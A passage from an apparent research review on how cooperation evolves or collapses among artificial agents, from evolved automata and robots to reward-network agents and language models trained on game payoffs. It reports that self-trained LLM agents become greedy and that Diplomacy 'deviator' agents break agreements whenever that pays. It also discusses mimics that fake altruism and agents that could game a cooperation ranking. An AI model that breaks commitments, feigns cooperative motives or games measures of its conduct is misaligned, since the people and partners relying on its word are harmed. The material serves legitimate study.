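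Axelrod then let the 20 players evolve against each other in ten runs of 50 to 150 generations. Cooperation typically fell for 10 or 20 generations, because few players responded to what their partners did and defecting against them was advantageous. Players who returned cooperation then spread, and cooperation rose again. Although García and van Veelen already see the cycle in these runs, the decline Axelrod describes started from random strategies, before reciprocity had evolved.

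Drift usually takes longer than that to remove established reciprocity. Each of Axelrod's 20 players had an average of half a mutation across its 70 genes per generation, so any particular gene, such as one that makes a player retaliate, mutated somewhere in the population about once every seven generations. A neutral mutation has a 1 in 20 chance of taking over a population of that size, so a neutral change to that gene would take over about once every 140 generations on average.

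David Fogel's 1993 experiments have the same limitation. According to García and van Veelen, he was the first to evolve finite automata for this game. His populations of 100 started with defectors and evolved highly reciprocal strategies with at most eight states. Most runs lasted 200 generations and a few lasted 1,000, which was too short to find out whether cooperation would also collapse. For comparison, a neutral mutant that takes over a Wright–Fisher population of 100 needs about 200 generations to do so.

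Kristian Lindgren ran his 1991 simulations for up to 90,000 generations, 450 times as long as most of Fogel's. SFI Press's introduction to Lindgren's paper highlights that players sometimes made mistakes and that mutation could lengthen a strategy's memory, which helped it anticipate its opponents. Cooperation still rose and collapsed among players that remembered up to five moves.

Lindgren also found a possible exception. In a model with finite automata described in *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models* (Lindgren, 1996), a very robust error-correcting strategy evolved. Its robustness is compatible with García and van Veelen's theorem, because the theorem does not cover players who make mistakes, and a strategy needs to correct errors only if players make them.

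### Neural networks that can grow

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let the size of players' neural networks evolve along with their behaviour. In each network, simple units called nodes passed weighted numbers to one another. Two input nodes received both players' payoffs from the last round, and an output node gave the probability of cooperating in the next one. Between these, a network could have up to ten cognitive nodes, which combined the inputs, and up to ten context nodes. Each context node stored the last value of one cognitive node and fed it back in the next round, so a network could build up a memory of many rounds. A network with neither kind of node always repeated its inherited opening move, which made it an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) or defector (ALLD).

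In every generation, each of 50 players met all the others. A player's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty that grew with the number of nodes. Players reproduced in proportion to fitness, and mutation could add or remove nodes and change the strength of connections. McNally and colleagues ran the model ten times with a repeated prisoner's dilemma (R = 6, S = 1, T = 7, P = 2) and ten times with a repeated snowdrift game (R = 5, S = 2, T = 8, P = 1). Each run lasted 50,000 generations.

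To track which strategies evolved, the researchers tested every network on a preset series of moves and assigned it to the closest of four types: ALLC, ALLD, TFT or win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). These labels are rough. Many TFT-like networks retaliated only after two or more defections, and some WSLS-like networks switched to constant defection against partners that hardly ever cooperated. Other networks cooperated at first and then turned to defection.

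The populations went through the familiar cycle in both games. Conditional cooperators spread first, because they could cooperate mostly with partners that cooperated back. Once cooperation was common, unconditional cooperators increased. This allowed unconditional defectors to spread, or harsher conditional players such as those that cooperate first and defect later.

Two features of the model help ALLC replace the networks that protect it. ALLC needs no internal nodes, so it avoids the penalty for them, and it makes fewer mistakes. A network's output approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. A player that always makes the same move can stay very close to one end of this range, but one that has to switch between moves usually stays further from the ends and errs more often. Selection probably removed the retaliators whenever defectors were rare, without the need for drift.

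In the prisoner's dilemma, larger networks were associated with less cooperation on average (a rank correlation of −0.23) and greater variance in cooperation. In the snowdrift game, average cooperation was almost uncorrelated with network size (0.009), but the variance in cooperation still increased with size. McNally and colleagues attribute the greater extremes to conditional strategies, which can raise cooperation enough for unconditional cooperators to spread and leave the population open to exploitation.

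The negative correlation between network size and cooperation may partly reflect the stage of the cycle at which large networks are common, so it does not show that large networks cause defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection favoured larger networks most strongly while cooperation was still low but rising from near zero. When cooperation was high, ALLC could do as well with fewer nodes. The variance is harder to reconcile with the hope that intelligence stabilises cooperation, since a settled population would vary less.

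### Robots that do not find reciprocity

Evolutionary robotics applies the same methods to neural networks that steer robots, usually in simulation. Robots can lose unused abilities just as TFT players can lose their readiness to retaliate. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes predator and prey robots that evolved against each other. At one stage the predators caught their prey so quickly that they seldom had time to hit a wall, and the predators lost the ability to avoid walls. Both sides kept changing their strategies.

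In some populations of simulated robots, reciprocity never evolves in the first place. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, Jean-Baptiste André and Stefano Nolfi had pairs of simulated robots collect food in an arena one metre square. Occasionally a robot got stuck. It could eventually free itself, but it did so five times faster if its partner came close and waited, which left the partner less time to forage. The same two robots stayed together throughout a trial, so they had many chances to repay help. Each robot had a memory neuron that tracked how often its partner had helped when it was stuck, as a share of all the times it had been stuck.

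Ten populations of robots evolved for 2,000 generations with unrelated partners and food as the only measure of fitness. They became good at foraging but hardly ever helped, and past help did not affect their behaviour. In an earlier experiment without the memory neuron, robots reached a stuck partner less often than they would have by accident, because they avoided collisions.

André and Nolfi checked that their robots could reciprocate. They rewarded robots for helping when the memory neuron indicated a helpful partner and penalised them for helping when it indicated an unhelpful one. After 1,500 generations they had an efficient reciprocator. They also bred a selfish robot and a robot that always helped, and measured the payoffs the three earned with each other. If a single mutation could turn any type into any other, these payoffs produced cycles of cooperation and defection in small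 populations. Large populations settled on a mixture in which cooperation predominated.

The types were actually much further apart. The researchers bred another 62 reciprocators while favouring similarity to the selfish robot. These differed from it at 25 positions in the neural network on average, and even the closest differed at 15. Each offspring had about 15 mutations on average, because each of the 1,456 digits in a robot's genome had a 1% chance of changing. But an efficient reciprocator needed many of the right changes together, and robots with only some of them did badly. Some watched their partner so closely that they neglected to eat, while others ran into their partner and could not separate from it.

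Selection can normally improve a poorly developed ability step by step, because each improvement raises fitness. But an improvement in reciprocity raises fitness only if enough other robots already reciprocate. This was less of an obstacle for McNally and colleagues' players, which only had to choose between two moves, while a robot also had to find its partner, approach it and then resume foraging.

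The bred robots also provide a small test of directly trained cooperation. André and Nolfi started ten populations with the robot that always helped and let them evolve for 1,000 generations with unrelated partners. Helping declined rapidly, before any conditional form of it could evolve. The designers had trained these robots to help, but selection now depended only on food, and nothing in their training ensured that helpers got more of it.

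The bred reciprocator did better when the researchers added about one copy of it per generation. These copies kept replacing reciprocators that mutation had damaged, so the experiment does not show how long reciprocity would have lasted without them. It does suggest that a designer can supply a strategy that selection would preserve but could not produce.

### Altruism among relatives

André and Nolfi's robots did evolve to help when every robot's partner was its own clone. In that experiment they freed a stuck partner about four times as often as they would have by accident. W. D. Hamilton had explained in 1964 why relatedness has this effect. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a costly act of help if

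rb − c > 0,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their genetic relatedness. Rearranged, the condition is r > c/b, the level of assortment above which even unconditional cooperators are safe from defectors.

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots that foraged in groups of eight. A robot that pushed a food item to a white wall could keep a reward of c or give it up so that the other seven shared a benefit of b. The robots had no memory of past interactions, so they could neither return help nor punish selfishness.

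The researchers controlled relatedness by filling groups with clones in different proportions. They combined five levels of relatedness (r), from 0 to 1, with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). For each of the 25 combinations, 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots evolved for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and almost disappeared whenever r was smaller.

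When r equalled c/b, selection favoured neither choice. The average level of sharing stayed close to its starting value of one half, but the populations drifted apart, and the variance between them was more than ten times as high as in the other treatments. Drift therefore affected sharing more strongly when sharing had no effect on the genes' success than when it did.

A simple case shows why sharing persisted without any threat. Suppose all eight robots in a group are clones, and a mutation has made them all selfish. Each robot gains c for every item it collects, while the rest of the group loses b. Because b is larger than c, each robot loses more from the others' selfishness than it gains from its own, so groups of selfish clones leave fewer descendants than groups that share.

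Two conditions for the usual collapse of cooperation are missing here. The altruists do not rely on retaliation for protection, so they cannot become vulnerable by losing the ability to retaliate. The costs and benefits of sharing also do not depend on how many robots share, so selfish mutants gain no new opportunity when altruists become common. Sharing can therefore be expected to last well beyond 500 generations if relatedness, costs and benefits do not change.

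The experimenters kept relatedness constant by forming new groups in each generation. Robots in unrelated groups shared almost nothing, even when a robot lost only 1% of what the others gained by its sharing. If a population of artificial agents cooperates because copies of the same agent usually meet each other, mixing it with other agents could remove the reason for cooperating, even if no agent changes at first.

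Agents can cooperate without relatedness or retaliation if cooperating is each agent's best option. Floreano and Keller describe groups of ten robots that could earn points by pushing tokens to a wall. A large token needed at least two robots and earned a point for everyone in the group, while a small token needed one robot and earned a point only for that robot. When only large tokens were available, the robots learned to push them together in all 20 populations. When small tokens were available too, unrelated robots always specialised in those, because small tokens were easier to push and earned them just as many points.

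### Trigger strategies that resisted mutants

In *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, Kuan and Salecha (2020) report a case in which reciprocity did not collapse. Their agents were automata that moved between states probabilistically, and mutation shifted the probabilities by small random amounts. Populations of 20 evolved for 1,000 generations. They tried nine ways of choosing parents and survivors, with 30 runs of each. Cooperation consistently became dominant in the four schemes in which only the highest-scoring agents survived, but it did not become dominant when survivors were chosen by chance.

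In one run that the researchers examined closely, the early agents mixed cooperation with occasional defection. This favoured less forgiving agents, and defection increased for a while. Once almost every agent responded to a defection by defecting for the rest of the game, occasional defection was no longer advantageous and cooperation became consistent. The resulting strategy, grim trigger, cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again. Most runs in which cooperation emerged converged on this strategy. More forgiving and more exploitative mutants continued to appear, but selection removed them.

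These runs were a fiftieth as long as McNally and colleagues', but still long enough for drift. In a Wright–Fisher population of 20, a neutral mutant that takes over does so in about 40 generations. The more forgiving mutants were therefore probably not neutral. Small shifts in the transition probabilities kept producing agents that occasionally defected, and agents that forgave them lost payoff. Grim trigger's retaliation therefore remained in use. Frequent mutation protects reciprocity in the same way in Tkadlec and colleagues' model. Keeping only the top scorers strengthens the effect, since even a tiny disadvantage can then decide which agents survive.

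The limited range of mutants may also have helped. Every new agent resembled its parent, so a very different strategy had little chance of appearing. Kuan and Salecha concluded that selection restored the population after small disturbances. They could not confirm that grim trigger was an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which would have to survive every mutant, because the range of mutants was so narrow. Their result does show that strong selection and constant small variations can preserve a threat for hundreds of generations.

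*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* offers weaker evidence of stability. It reports average cooperation of 81% in ten runs with 100 agents, but each run lasted only 200 generations. The agents could only switch among ten strategies that the researchers had written, although the title refers to deep reinforcement learning and genetic optimisation. The study leaves the genetic search to future work. About five agents in each generation adopted one of the ten strategies at random. This kept defectors in the population and made retaliation useful, but the cooperators never faced a strategy outside the list.

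### Strategies that recognise their own kind

A population could also protect itself by cooperating only with its own members. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found that such behaviour can evolve without being programmed. They compared 164 strategies, two at a time, in populations of 2 to 14 players. Each game lasted 200 rounds, and the Moran process continued until one strategy had taken over. They repeated each contest 1,000 times.

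For this study, the researchers trained three finite automata to take over populations in which each started with half the places. The training did not reward cooperation as such. Two of the automata, TF1 and TF2, developed a handshake, a sequence of opening moves by which a strategy recognises its own copies. TF1 cooperates twice, defects once, and then cooperates if its partner has done the same. TF3 has no handshake. It cooperates with any cooperative partner, but after a few defections by its partner, it defects for the rest of the game.

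The next table shows how often a single invader took over from 13 residents. It includes Grudger, another name for grim trigger. A neutral invader would succeed in about 7% of attempts.

| Residents | Handshake | Average over all invaders | Median invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF1 | yes | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| TF2 | yes | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| TF3 | no | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| Grudger | no | 4.1% | 7.9% |

The medians show the effect of the handshake. Many of the 164 strategies never defect first, so they cooperate with Grudger in every round, earn exactly what it earns, and can replace it by drift. TF1 defects against these same strategies once they fail to defect in the third round. An unconditional cooperator therefore does much worse than the TF1 residents and can't spread by drift, which is the usual first step from reciprocity to collapse.

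Handshakes made strategies worse at invading. The best invader of a population of 14 was an automaton from the same researchers' earlier work, trained to earn high payoffs in tournaments. Starting from a single copy, it took over in 21% of attempts on average. TF1 ranked only 46th. An early defection provokes retaliation from many cooperative strategies, and a lone invader meets almost no other strategies that recognise its signal. Knight and colleagues conclude that maximising payoff can lead to cooperation, but that the resulting strategies resist invasion less well than those with handshakes.

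The contests involved only two strategies at a time and no mutation, so they could not show whether TF1 can resist a sequence of mutants. A mutant that gave TF1's handshake but never punished later defections would earn the same as the residents and could spread by drift. A second mutant could then give the handshake and defect from the fourth round on. TF1 could therefore still be invaded in the way García and van Veelen describe, although the invaders would have to give the handshake. Such invaders could easily arise by mutation from TF1 itself, since they would inherit its opening moves.

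The protection also limits whom the agents cooperate with. TF2 defected against nearly every other strategy in the study, including many that would have cooperated with it throughout. A population of such agents can cooperate internally and still fail to cooperate with willing partners from another designer.

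## Selecting agents' motives and learning rules instead of their strategies

Agents can inherit a motive or a learning rule instead of a strategy, and work out their behaviour from it. They adjust to their partners during their lifetimes, and their payoffs determine which motives or learning rules the next generation inherits.

Selecting motives and learning rules might make cooperation last longer. If agents with fixed strategies drift from tit-for-tat (TFT) to unconditional cooperation (ALLC), the population can regain the ability to retaliate only through mutation. Agents that learn could start retaliating as soon as a defector exploited them, if their motives led them to.

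Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach, and Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered it in 1992. It separates an agent's payoff, which determines how many copies the agent leaves, from what the agent tries to maximise. For example, an agent may care about its partner, but the concern spreads only if agents with it earn more than agents without it.

### Motives that partners can see

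A visible motive can pay because partners respond to it. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews models in which two agents choose how much effort to make. In a simple case of teamwork, an agent that makes effort x while its partner makes effort y earns

π(x, y) = (10 + y/2)x − x².

The partner's effort makes the agent's own effort more productive, and x² is the payoff the agent loses by making that effort. Suppose each agent maximises π(x, y) + απ(y, x), where α is the weight it gives to its partner's payoff. Two selfish agents (α = 0) each make an effort of 6.67 and earn 44.4. If one of them has α = 1/3, it raises its effort to 7.27. Its partner can see that it will work harder and raises its own effort to 6.82, because that effort is now more productive. The altruist then earns 44.6, slightly more than an agent in a selfish pair, so altruism can spread. Once every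 agent has α = 1/3, the stable weight in this game, each earns 46.9.

Selection can also favour spite, for the same reason. Suppose two agents fish in the same lake and each one's effort reduces the other's catch, so that an agent earns (10 − y/2)x − x², where x is its own effort and y is its partner's. Two selfish agents earn 16 each. An agent with α = −1/2 fishes more, its partner responds by fishing less, and the spiteful agent earns 16.02 while its partner earns 15.0. The stable value of α is −0.2, at which each agent in the population earns only 15.6. When motives are visible, selection therefore favours altruism only in games where an agent's effort encourages its partner to make more effort.

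### Mimics

An agent that looks altruistic but is selfish can do better than the altruists. In the teamwork example, altruists with α = 1/3 make an effort of 7.5 when they expect to meet another altruist, and they earn 46.9 from each other. A mimic that maximises its own payoff responds to an altruist with an effort of 6.875 and earns 47.3, while the altruist earns 44.5. Two mimics who take each other for altruists earn 45.1 each, which is more than an altruist earns from a mimic. Mimics therefore spread whatever their share of the population, until agents can no longer judge from a partner's appearance whether it is altruistic.

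In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) followed the consequences over many mutations. Their mutants give up some payoff to send a signal before each round, cooperate with anyone who sends the same signal, and defect against everyone else. These mutants can invade a population of defectors. Other mutants then copy the signal and defect against everyone, which ends cooperation until a group with a new signal appears. As the probability of mutation approaches zero, the population cooperates half the time on average, although the published version says only that this fraction is positive. In simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation could last for long periods.

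In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) let both agents' motives and their skill at deceiving others about them evolve. They found that an outcome in which no one chooses at random is stable essentially only if it is an efficient Nash equilibrium. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no such outcome, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium and mutual defection is not efficient. Cooperative motives are safer from deception in games where a deceiver gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator.

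### Motives that partners cannot see

If motives are hidden, partners cannot respond to them, so an agent that gives up payoff out of concern for its partner gets nothing in return. In 2007 the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied this case for agents who meet at random and have a finite number of moves. They found that stable motives must lead agents to play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their payoffs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this means that both agents defect, whatever their motives are.

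Assortment changes this result. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, considered agents who cannot see each other's motives but are more likely than chance to meet their own kind. They found that evolution favours agents who maximise

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here x is the agent's own strategy, y is its partner's, and π(x, y) is x's payoff against y. The term π(x, x) is what the agent would earn if its partner also played x. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to this imagined case. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 always does what would be best if everybody did it. Alger and Weibull call κ the degree of morality, and its stable value equals the degree of assortment r.

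Suppose the residents play y and a few mutants play x. A mutant meets another mutant with probability r and otherwise almost always meets a resident, so its average payoff is (1 − r)π(x, y) + rπ(x, x). A resident with κ = r maximises this same expression. Such residents therefore already play the strategy that would give a rare mutant the highest payoff, and a mutant that behaves differently usually gets less.

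In a one-shot donation game, an agent with this motive cooperates if κ is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the stable motive therefore leads to cooperation if r exceeds one third. Defectors cannot invade a population of ALLC players under the same condition, which is also when selection favoured sharing among related robots.

With other payoffs, agents can cooperate some of the time. In a working-paper version of *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) give the example of a prisoner's dilemma with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. Agents never cooperate if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. Between these values, the probability that they cooperate rises with κ and is 2/3 at κ = 1/2.

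Hidden motives protect cooperation no better than inherited strategies. Alger and Weibull show that if agents always have a single best reply, evolving motives produce the same behaviour as evolving strategies. They also point out that if every motive can arise, no motive is strictly stable, because some other motive produces the same behaviour and payoff. In a repeated game, drift could therefore still replace agents whose motives lead them to play TFT with agents whose motives lead them to play ALLC.

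### Learning rules that evolve

The economic models assume that agents find an equilibrium, but learners may get stuck in a bad one. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets agents' learning rules evolve. Two players with random memory-one strategies play a donation game that lasts 1,000 rounds on average. At each learning step, a player considers a small change to its strategy and works out what it would earn against its partner's current strategy. A selfish learner accepts the change if its own payoff would rise.

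The alternative rule balances efficiency against fairness. A fair-minded learner judges some changes by whether they would raise the two players' total payoff and others by whether they would bring the two payoffs closer together. If the players currently earn π₁ and π₂ per round, it uses the total payoff with probability

ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)² / 2σ²)

and the difference in payoffs otherwise. The parameter σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates, and in the donation game it is 0.1. When the players earn the same, the learner considers only the total. When their payoffs differ by 0.1, it uses the total 61% of the time, and when they differ by 0.3, only 1% of the time.

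In 100,000 runs with b = 2 and c = 1, about 6% of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection. When a fair-minded learner replaced one of the selfish learners, most pairs ended up cooperating.

McAvoy and colleagues traced how this happens by starting both players as defectors. Their payoffs are equal but low, so the fair-minded learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff, and its concern for fairness then keeps it from cooperating unconditionally, so it learns to cooperate depending on its partner's moves. At some point cooperation becomes the selfish partner's best reply, and the partner learns to cooperate too. Two selfish learners who start as defectors keep defecting, because neither gains by cooperating first.

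Both parts of the rule are necessary. Learners who cared only about the total payoff ended up cooperating unconditionally while their selfish partners defected. Learners who cared only about fairness earned as much as their partners, but both earned little. Learners who combined fairness with selfishness did about as well as those who were only selfish.

To see which rule would spread, McAvoy and colleagues put the average payoffs for each pairing into the replicator equation. The result depended on how long the players could learn before selection compared them:

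| Learning steps before selection | Outcome at b = 2 and c = 1 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Either rule can take over, depending on its initial share |
| More than about 60 | Fair-minded learning takes over |

The fair-minded learner at first gives up payoff to get cooperation started, and it needs time to earn this back. Selfish learning therefore won when learning rules changed about as fast as strategies, and lost when the rules changed much more slowly. With enough time, fair-minded learners took over even if only one player in 1,000 used their rule at the start.

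In every game in the study, a selfish learner earned at least as much as its fair-minded partner, but its learning rule could still die out. Selection depends on how a player's earnings compare with those of the whole population, and selfish learners earned little from each other, while fair-minded learners earned close to the full reward for cooperation with either type.

In this model, the selfish partner responds to the fair-minded learner's actions, so the learner has this advantage even if its motive is hidden. An impostor would have to act the same way to get the same response, and would gain nothing by only looking fair-minded.

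Drift remains a danger. The evolutionary competition included only the two rules and left out learners who care about the total payoff but not about fairness. Among fair-minded learners, such players would probably cooperate fully and earn about the same as everyone else. They could then spread by drift, and selfish learners could exploit them. This would resemble the sequence in which TFT gives way to ALLC and then to defection, except that the population would lose its concern for fairness instead of its readiness to retaliate.

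However, recovery should be easier than it is for TFT, because even a single fair-minded learner does better than the selfish learners around it if it has enough time to learn. Periods of defection might therefore be short, even if cooperation still collapsed from time to time.

Fair-mindedness can reduce a player's earnings when their partner cannot learn. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing it was a program. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one, which kept three quarters of any gains from cooperation. Against either program, people would have earned the most money by cooperating in every round. In the first three rounds, they cooperated 31% of the time with each program. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortionate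 one.

Simulated fair-minded learners showed the same difference, while selfish learners learned to cooperate with both programs. A player who always cooperated with the extortionate program would average about €0.19 per round, while one who defected to keep the payoffs equal would average €0.10. Selection could therefore remove concern for fairness from a population with many fixed extortioners.

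### Reward functions that evolve

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) combined evolution with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Groups of five agents collected apples in one of two simulated worlds for 1,000 steps at a time. In Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to remove waste from the water supply, and removing waste earned no reward. In Harvest, apples grew back faster where more of them remained and stopped growing where agents had picked them all. Agents could also fine each other, which reduced the fining agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

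Each agent learned from its apples and fines plus an intrinsic reward. A second, very small neural network calculated this reward from what all five agents had recently earned. Depending on its weights, the reward network could make an agent value, dislike or ignore other agents' success. Evolution changed these weights in a population of 50 agents, while reinforcement learning changed the agents' behaviour.

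Wang and colleagues expected selection to fail if every agent had its own reward network and met the others at random. An agent that learned to clean because it valued other agents' apples would give up apples of its own, while selfish agents in its group would benefit just as much from the cleaning. Since each agent's own score determined whether its reward network spread, the selfish agents' networks would spread instead.

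They tried two remedies. The first ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup the ranking depended on how many steps an agent had spent cleaning, and in Harvest on how far its score fell below the group's average. The second kept random groups but gave all five members the same reward network. The reward network's success then depended on the group's total score, while each agent's behavioural network still competed on that agent's score.

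| Reward network | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total score near 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Similar rank | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Similar rank | Very high scores in both |
| One per group | Random | About as high |

A group scores 400 in Harvest if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The best results matched those of agents that earlier researchers had given a hand-designed aversion to inequality.

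Grouping similar agents had no effect on cooperation without reward networks. The agents learned within each session, and a selfish learner in a group of cleaners still earned more by picking apples than by cleaning. Grouping could favour cooperation only when agents inherited a motive that selection could act on.

Reward networks worked better when they responded to the rewards agents had recently received than when they responded to the rewards agents expected. Expectations were useful only after the agents had learned to predict their rewards, and training with expectation-based networks was less stable. In Harvest, groups with shared networks of this kind also fined each other more and divided the apples less equally.

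The ranking assumes that cooperation is easy to measure accurately, but an agent might raise its rank in Cleanup by using the cleaning action where it did no good. Shared reward networks avoid the ranking, but they require somebody to add up the group's scores and select on that total. Cooperation that spreads this way is not purely payoff-selected, because the designers selected motives for their effect on everyone's payoff, even though they did not reward cleaning or restraint directly. The agents also had perfect knowledge of each other's rewards, and Wang and colleagues suggest studying noise and deception in later work.

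### What keeps an evolved motive in place

A motive can last longer than a strategy if it governs behaviour in many situations. Suppose agents with assortment r = 0.5 play only a donation game in which cooperation costs a third of its benefit. Agents with κ above 1/3 all cooperate, so κ can drift anywhere between 1/3 and 1. Now suppose they also play two other games, one in which the cost is 45% of the benefit and one in which it is 55%. Agents with κ below 0.45 defect in the 45% game, where cooperation would have earned them more, and agents with κ above 0.55 cooperate in the 55% game, where it earns them less. Selection then keeps κ between 0.45 and 0.55.

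This protection depends on how agents inherit their motives. If a single number governs every game, a mutation that weakens cooperation in a rare situation also changes behaviour in common ones, where selection can act on it. If the motive has many separate parts, those that rarely affect behaviour can drift, as TFT's unused threat to retaliate can. Wang and colleagues found signs of this drift in their shared reward networks, where the first-layer weights took arbitrary positive values. They attribute this to the random choice of partners, which left selection only weakly favouring one value over another.

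The conditions that favoured the motive also have to continue. If agents with κ = 0.5 begin to meet at random, they keep cooperating in the game with b = 3 and c = 1, but a selfish mutant among them earns 3 while they earn 2 from each other, so its descendants will replace them. Fair-minded learners face a similar risk if an operator starts to replace agents after a few learning steps, before later gains can make up for their early losses.

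## Training agents directly to cooperate

Selection keeps a cooperative motive only as long as agents with that motive earn more than agents without it. Wang and colleagues relied on evolution to produce a concern for others, but a designer can avoid this condition by rewarding cooperation directly in training. The reward can include the partner's payoff or the whole group's total. It can also depend on the agent's conduct, for example as rated by people or another model. Designers can also train an agent to imitate cooperative behaviour.

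### Adding the partner's payoff to the reward

Suppose an agent in the donation game learns from the reward

r_own + w·r_partner,

where w is the weight on the partner's payoff. Cooperating costs the agent c and adds wb to its reward, so it is the better move whenever wb exceeds c, whatever the partner does. With b = 3 and c = 1, any w above 1/3 is enough. This is the same threshold as in Hamilton's rule, with w in place of relatedness, but a designer can choose w freely, even for agents that have nothing in common.

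The trained agent also cooperates with unconditional defectors (ALLD), losing 1 per round while the defector gains 3. But with w = 1/2, its reward is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 per round, more than the 0 it would get from mutual defection. So more training with the same reward will not teach it to stop cooperating with them.

Such an agent is as easy to exploit as an unconditional cooperator (ALLC), but its cooperation doesn't drift while its parameters stay fixed. Even if training continues, a change that made the agent defect would lower its reward by 0.5 per round, so training would tend to reverse it. An agent that earns more can still replace it, as happened to the more cooperative models in *CoopEval*.

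With other payoffs, placing a moderate weight w on the partner's payoff can make an agent help defectors and exploit cooperators. This happens at w = 1/2 in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where cooperation gives the higher reward against a defector if w is above 1/4, but against a cooperator only if w is above 2/3. Setting w = 1, which rewards the two players' total, makes cooperation the better move against both.

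A reward of this kind can favour retaliation against a partner that responds to it. In the donation game with w = 1/2, defecting for one round lowers the agent's reward by 0.5, and each later round in which the partner cooperates raises it by 2.5. ALLD never responds, so retaliating against it achieves nothing. An agent that trains only with copies of itself may have little chance to learn when retaliation helps, because its partners soon cooperate all the time.

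### Language models trained on their own payoff or on the total

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of training in three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs just given. They called the moves A and B so that the models would not simply reproduce material about the game from their training data.

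In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player. Both players can see all the values, but they cannot send messages. Each player states how many of each item it wants. If the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each of ten coins is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then claim coins under the same rule. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, so each player averages 27.5 per round. If they always leave all the coins to the player with the winning hand, each averages 50.

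Piche and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, which their developers had already trained to respond helpfully to requests. They used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with about four to eight billion parameters. Each model played against itself and learned only from its own payoff. Training compared each game's payoff with the average from similar games and made the choices in above-average games more likely.

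Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them at first earned more than they would have from mutual defection, but lost this advantage as training went on. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other honestly which hand they held but still claimed all the coins.

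Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length, so the fixed number of rounds is probably not the cause. A more likely cause is that each agent adjusts to its partner's current behavior. If the partner does not yet retaliate reliably, greedier choices earn more, and both agents learn to make them.

Training on the sum of both payoffs produced cooperators. Across eight training runs of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with different random seeds, these agents averaged 49.9 per round with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. When they met selfish agents, which were trained on their own payoff, they earned 17.5 and the selfish agents earned 50.6. Two selfish agents earned 27.5 each. A selfish agent therefore earns more than a cooperator against either kind of partner, though only slightly more when its partner is a cooperator.

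Summed rewards solve the problem only if everyone's agents have them. García and Traulsen point out that giving all agents the same built-in reward requires some central control, and that whoever has it could simply order the agents to cooperate.

### Agents that keep their agreements

An older experiment shows the same weakness in agents whose designers built in cooperation by hand. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that could play Diplomacy but not communicate. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They often need each other's support, but no rule forces them to keep their promises.

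The researchers gave the agents a procedure for making agreements about the next turn. The agents simulated possible outcomes of various deals and looked for ones that would benefit both sides. They kept every agreement because their program only let them choose moves that the agreement allowed. With the more detailed of two kinds of agreement, negotiators won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate.

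Kramár and colleagues then introduced deviators, which made agreements but broke them whenever another move looked better. The more sophisticated deviators assumed that their partners would keep their word and chose the best move on that basis. They won two to three times as often as the agents that always kept agreements.

The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, an agent stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with it. In the second, it also tried to harm the deviator for the rest of the game. It chose moves by

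V_own − αV_deviator,

where V is a player's estimated chance of winning and α was 1. This is the earlier reward with w = −1, applied only to players who have broken an agreement. The second remedy worked better, and when most of the players used it, deviators won less often than the agents that kept their agreements.

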